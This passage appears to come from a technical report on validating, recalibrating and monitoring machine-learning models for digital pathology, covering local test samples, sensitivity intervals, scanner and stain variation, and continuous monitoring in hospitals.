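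The College of American Pathologists released its latest checklists in December 2025 (*CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront*, 2025). They include a revised section on digital pathology, which Newitt links partly to the growth of AI.

Detailed methods are less settled. Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, noted that laboratories had no formal guidelines for verifying or validating machine learning systems, and proposed some recommendations. The college was still preparing a fuller guide in December 2025, according to Albert (2025) in *Working out AI validation and implementation*. Allerton (2026), in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, reports that guidance from the Digital Pathology Association now treats validation across scanners as essential.

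The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation requires manufacturers to provide and update evidence of analytical and clinical performance. In its European instructions for Genius, Hologic (2023) again specifies the ThinPrep stain and its staining protocol. It refers users to a summary of safety and performance in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, and asks them to report serious incidents to the company and the national authority.

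### Choosing and labelling a local sample

A local test should use slides from the kinds of patients the hospital intends to use the model for. Consecutive cases are a good starting point because nobody has selected them for being clear or well stained. Pathologists should label them without seeing the model's output. The hospital should also set the cut-off and the minimum acceptable performance before looking at the results.

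The number of cancers determines how precisely the test can measure sensitivity. If a model finds a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cancers, the Wilson 95% interval for its true sensitivity is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

| Cancers found | Observed sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
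| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| 380 of 400 | 95% | 92% to 97% |

Finding 95 of 100 cancers isn't quite enough to rule out a sensitivity below 90%. This assumes one independent result per patient, so ten slides from one patient don't count as ten cancers.

If 10% of patients have cancer, a hospital needs about 1,000 consecutive patients to collect 100 cancers. It can save time by adding known cancers from its archive, but it must then use its real prevalence to calculate the share of positive calls that are right. Archived slides may also be in worse condition than new ones. CAP Today's *Technical considerations during validation of Genius digital diagnostic system* (2026) reports that, of 909 archived slides used to validate Genius, 21 failed initial imaging and 13 could not be scanned at all, mostly because of scratched coverslips. A hospital should report slides that fail separately,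 because leaving them out can make the system look more reliable than it is.

### Comparing scanners and stain batches

An overall result can hide a problem with one scanner, but checking each scanner separately leaves few cases for each. If four scanners each process 25 of the 100 cancers, even a score of 24 out of 25 leaves an interval of 80% to 99%. Scanning the same slides on every scanner, as Thiringer and colleagues did, is more informative.

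Suppose a hospital scans 200 slides on both its old and new scanners, and the model gives the same call on 188 of them. If 11 of the 12 changed calls went from positive to negative, the new scanner has probably made the model less likely to report cancer, despite the 94% agreement. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.6% of the time. The hospital could then check the 11 calls against the pathologists' labels to see how many were missed cancers and how many were corrected false alarms.

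Differences in staining should be tested separately from differences in scanner. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) used PLISM, the dataset of matched tissue, to test whether a tile's ten nearest matches included its counterpart from another scanner or stain. With Virchow2, they did 61% of the time across scanners and 31% across stains. All seven models tested did worse across stains, partly because PLISM uses neighbouring sections for different stains.

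To allow for this, a hospital can cut three neighbouring sections from each of several blocks, then stain two in one batch and the third in another. Differences in the model's output between the first two show how much it varies without a change of batch. If the third differs more, staining is the likely cause. The hospital should also report accuracy by stain batch in its ordinary sample, since a few test blocks may not cover all the variation in routine work.

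### Checking probabilities and adjusting them

If doctors will use a model's probabilities, the hospital has to compare them with how often patients actually have the disease. Among 100 patients with predictions close to 30%, about 30 should have the disease. If 50 do, the model underestimates their risk. The hospital should check this separately for each scanner, because overestimates on one scanner's images can cancel underestimates on another's when the data are pooled.

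The simplest correction changes the cut-off. Recalibration changes the probabilities themselves, often with

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the original probability and $p'$ the corrected one. The hospital chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit some of its labelled cases, then tests the result on others.

If only the prevalence has changed, a more direct correction is to multiply the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. For example, if prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, the prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so a prediction of 50% (odds of 1) becomes 10%.

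This correction can do harm when the images have changed rather than the prevalence. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues showing that confusing the two can make calibration worse. For example, a new scanner might lower a patient's prediction from a correct 50% to 30%. If staff see lower scores and wrongly conclude that prevalence has fallen from 50% to 30%, the correction will lower the prediction again, to about 16%. Labelled local cases would show that prevalence hadn't changed.

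Recalibration can't correct a wrong ranking. Suppose two patients with cancer score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1. With a positive $b$, the formula keeps the scores in the same order, so the patient without cancer at 0.6 stays above the patient with cancer at 0.4. No cut-off can separate the two groups, and the AUROC remains 0.75. Recalibrating each scanner separately can improve the ranking of patients across scanners, but not among patients scanned on the same machine.

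If the ranking is poor, the model needs better images or retraining. Gustafsson and Rantalainen found that adding more Radboud slides didn't consistently improve grading at Karolinska, but replacing a small share of the training slides with Karolinska slides brought performance close to that of a model trained only on Karolinska slides. A hospital that retrains a model this way has to test it on local patients who weren't in the training set.

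### Repeating the test and monitoring the model

A hospital should repeat the relevant checks whenever it changes something that could affect the images or the model.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New scanner, or new scanner software | scan a stored set of slides on the old and new set-ups |
| New stain, reagent lot or protocol | stain neighbouring sections the old and new ways |
| New model version or foundation model | run both versions on stored images, then recheck calibration and cut-off |
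| New patient group or type of specimen | collect and label a new sample |

Slides in the stored set age, so the hospital should scan them on both machines at about the same time instead of relying on years-old scans. If the hospital changes foundation models, it should check calibration again, even if the new model is more robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that gains in robustness sometimes came with worse calibration.

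Some changes go unnoticed, so hospitals also need to monitor models continuously. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* describes how the Geneva University Hospitals monitor a model they developed to detect the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach biopsies. Software checks slides for scanning and staining problems. The hospitals also track the ratio of positive to negative calls and the distribution of scores within each group.

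These measures need no new labels, but they can miss serious failures. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer and a model has 90% sensitivity and specificity, so it calls 18% of slides positive. If its sensitivity falls to 60%, it misses four times as many cancers, but the share of positive calls falls only to 15%. Among 200 slides, positive calls would drop from 36 to 30, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation of about five. If false positives rose at the same time, the share might not fall at all. The measures can also give a false warning, because a visible change in the images doesn't always affect a model's accuracy.

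Hospitals therefore also need to compare a random sample of the model's recent results, including negative ones, with a reliable diagnosis. The College of American Pathologists considers the usual laboratory schedule suitable for AI as well, with quality control at least daily when a test is in use, calibration checks every six months and external assessment at least twice a year. It warns that standard test cases sent to every laboratory may not reveal a problem with local slides. A pathologist can confirm whether a biopsy contains cancer by examining the slide, but confirming a predicted mutation requires a molecular test.
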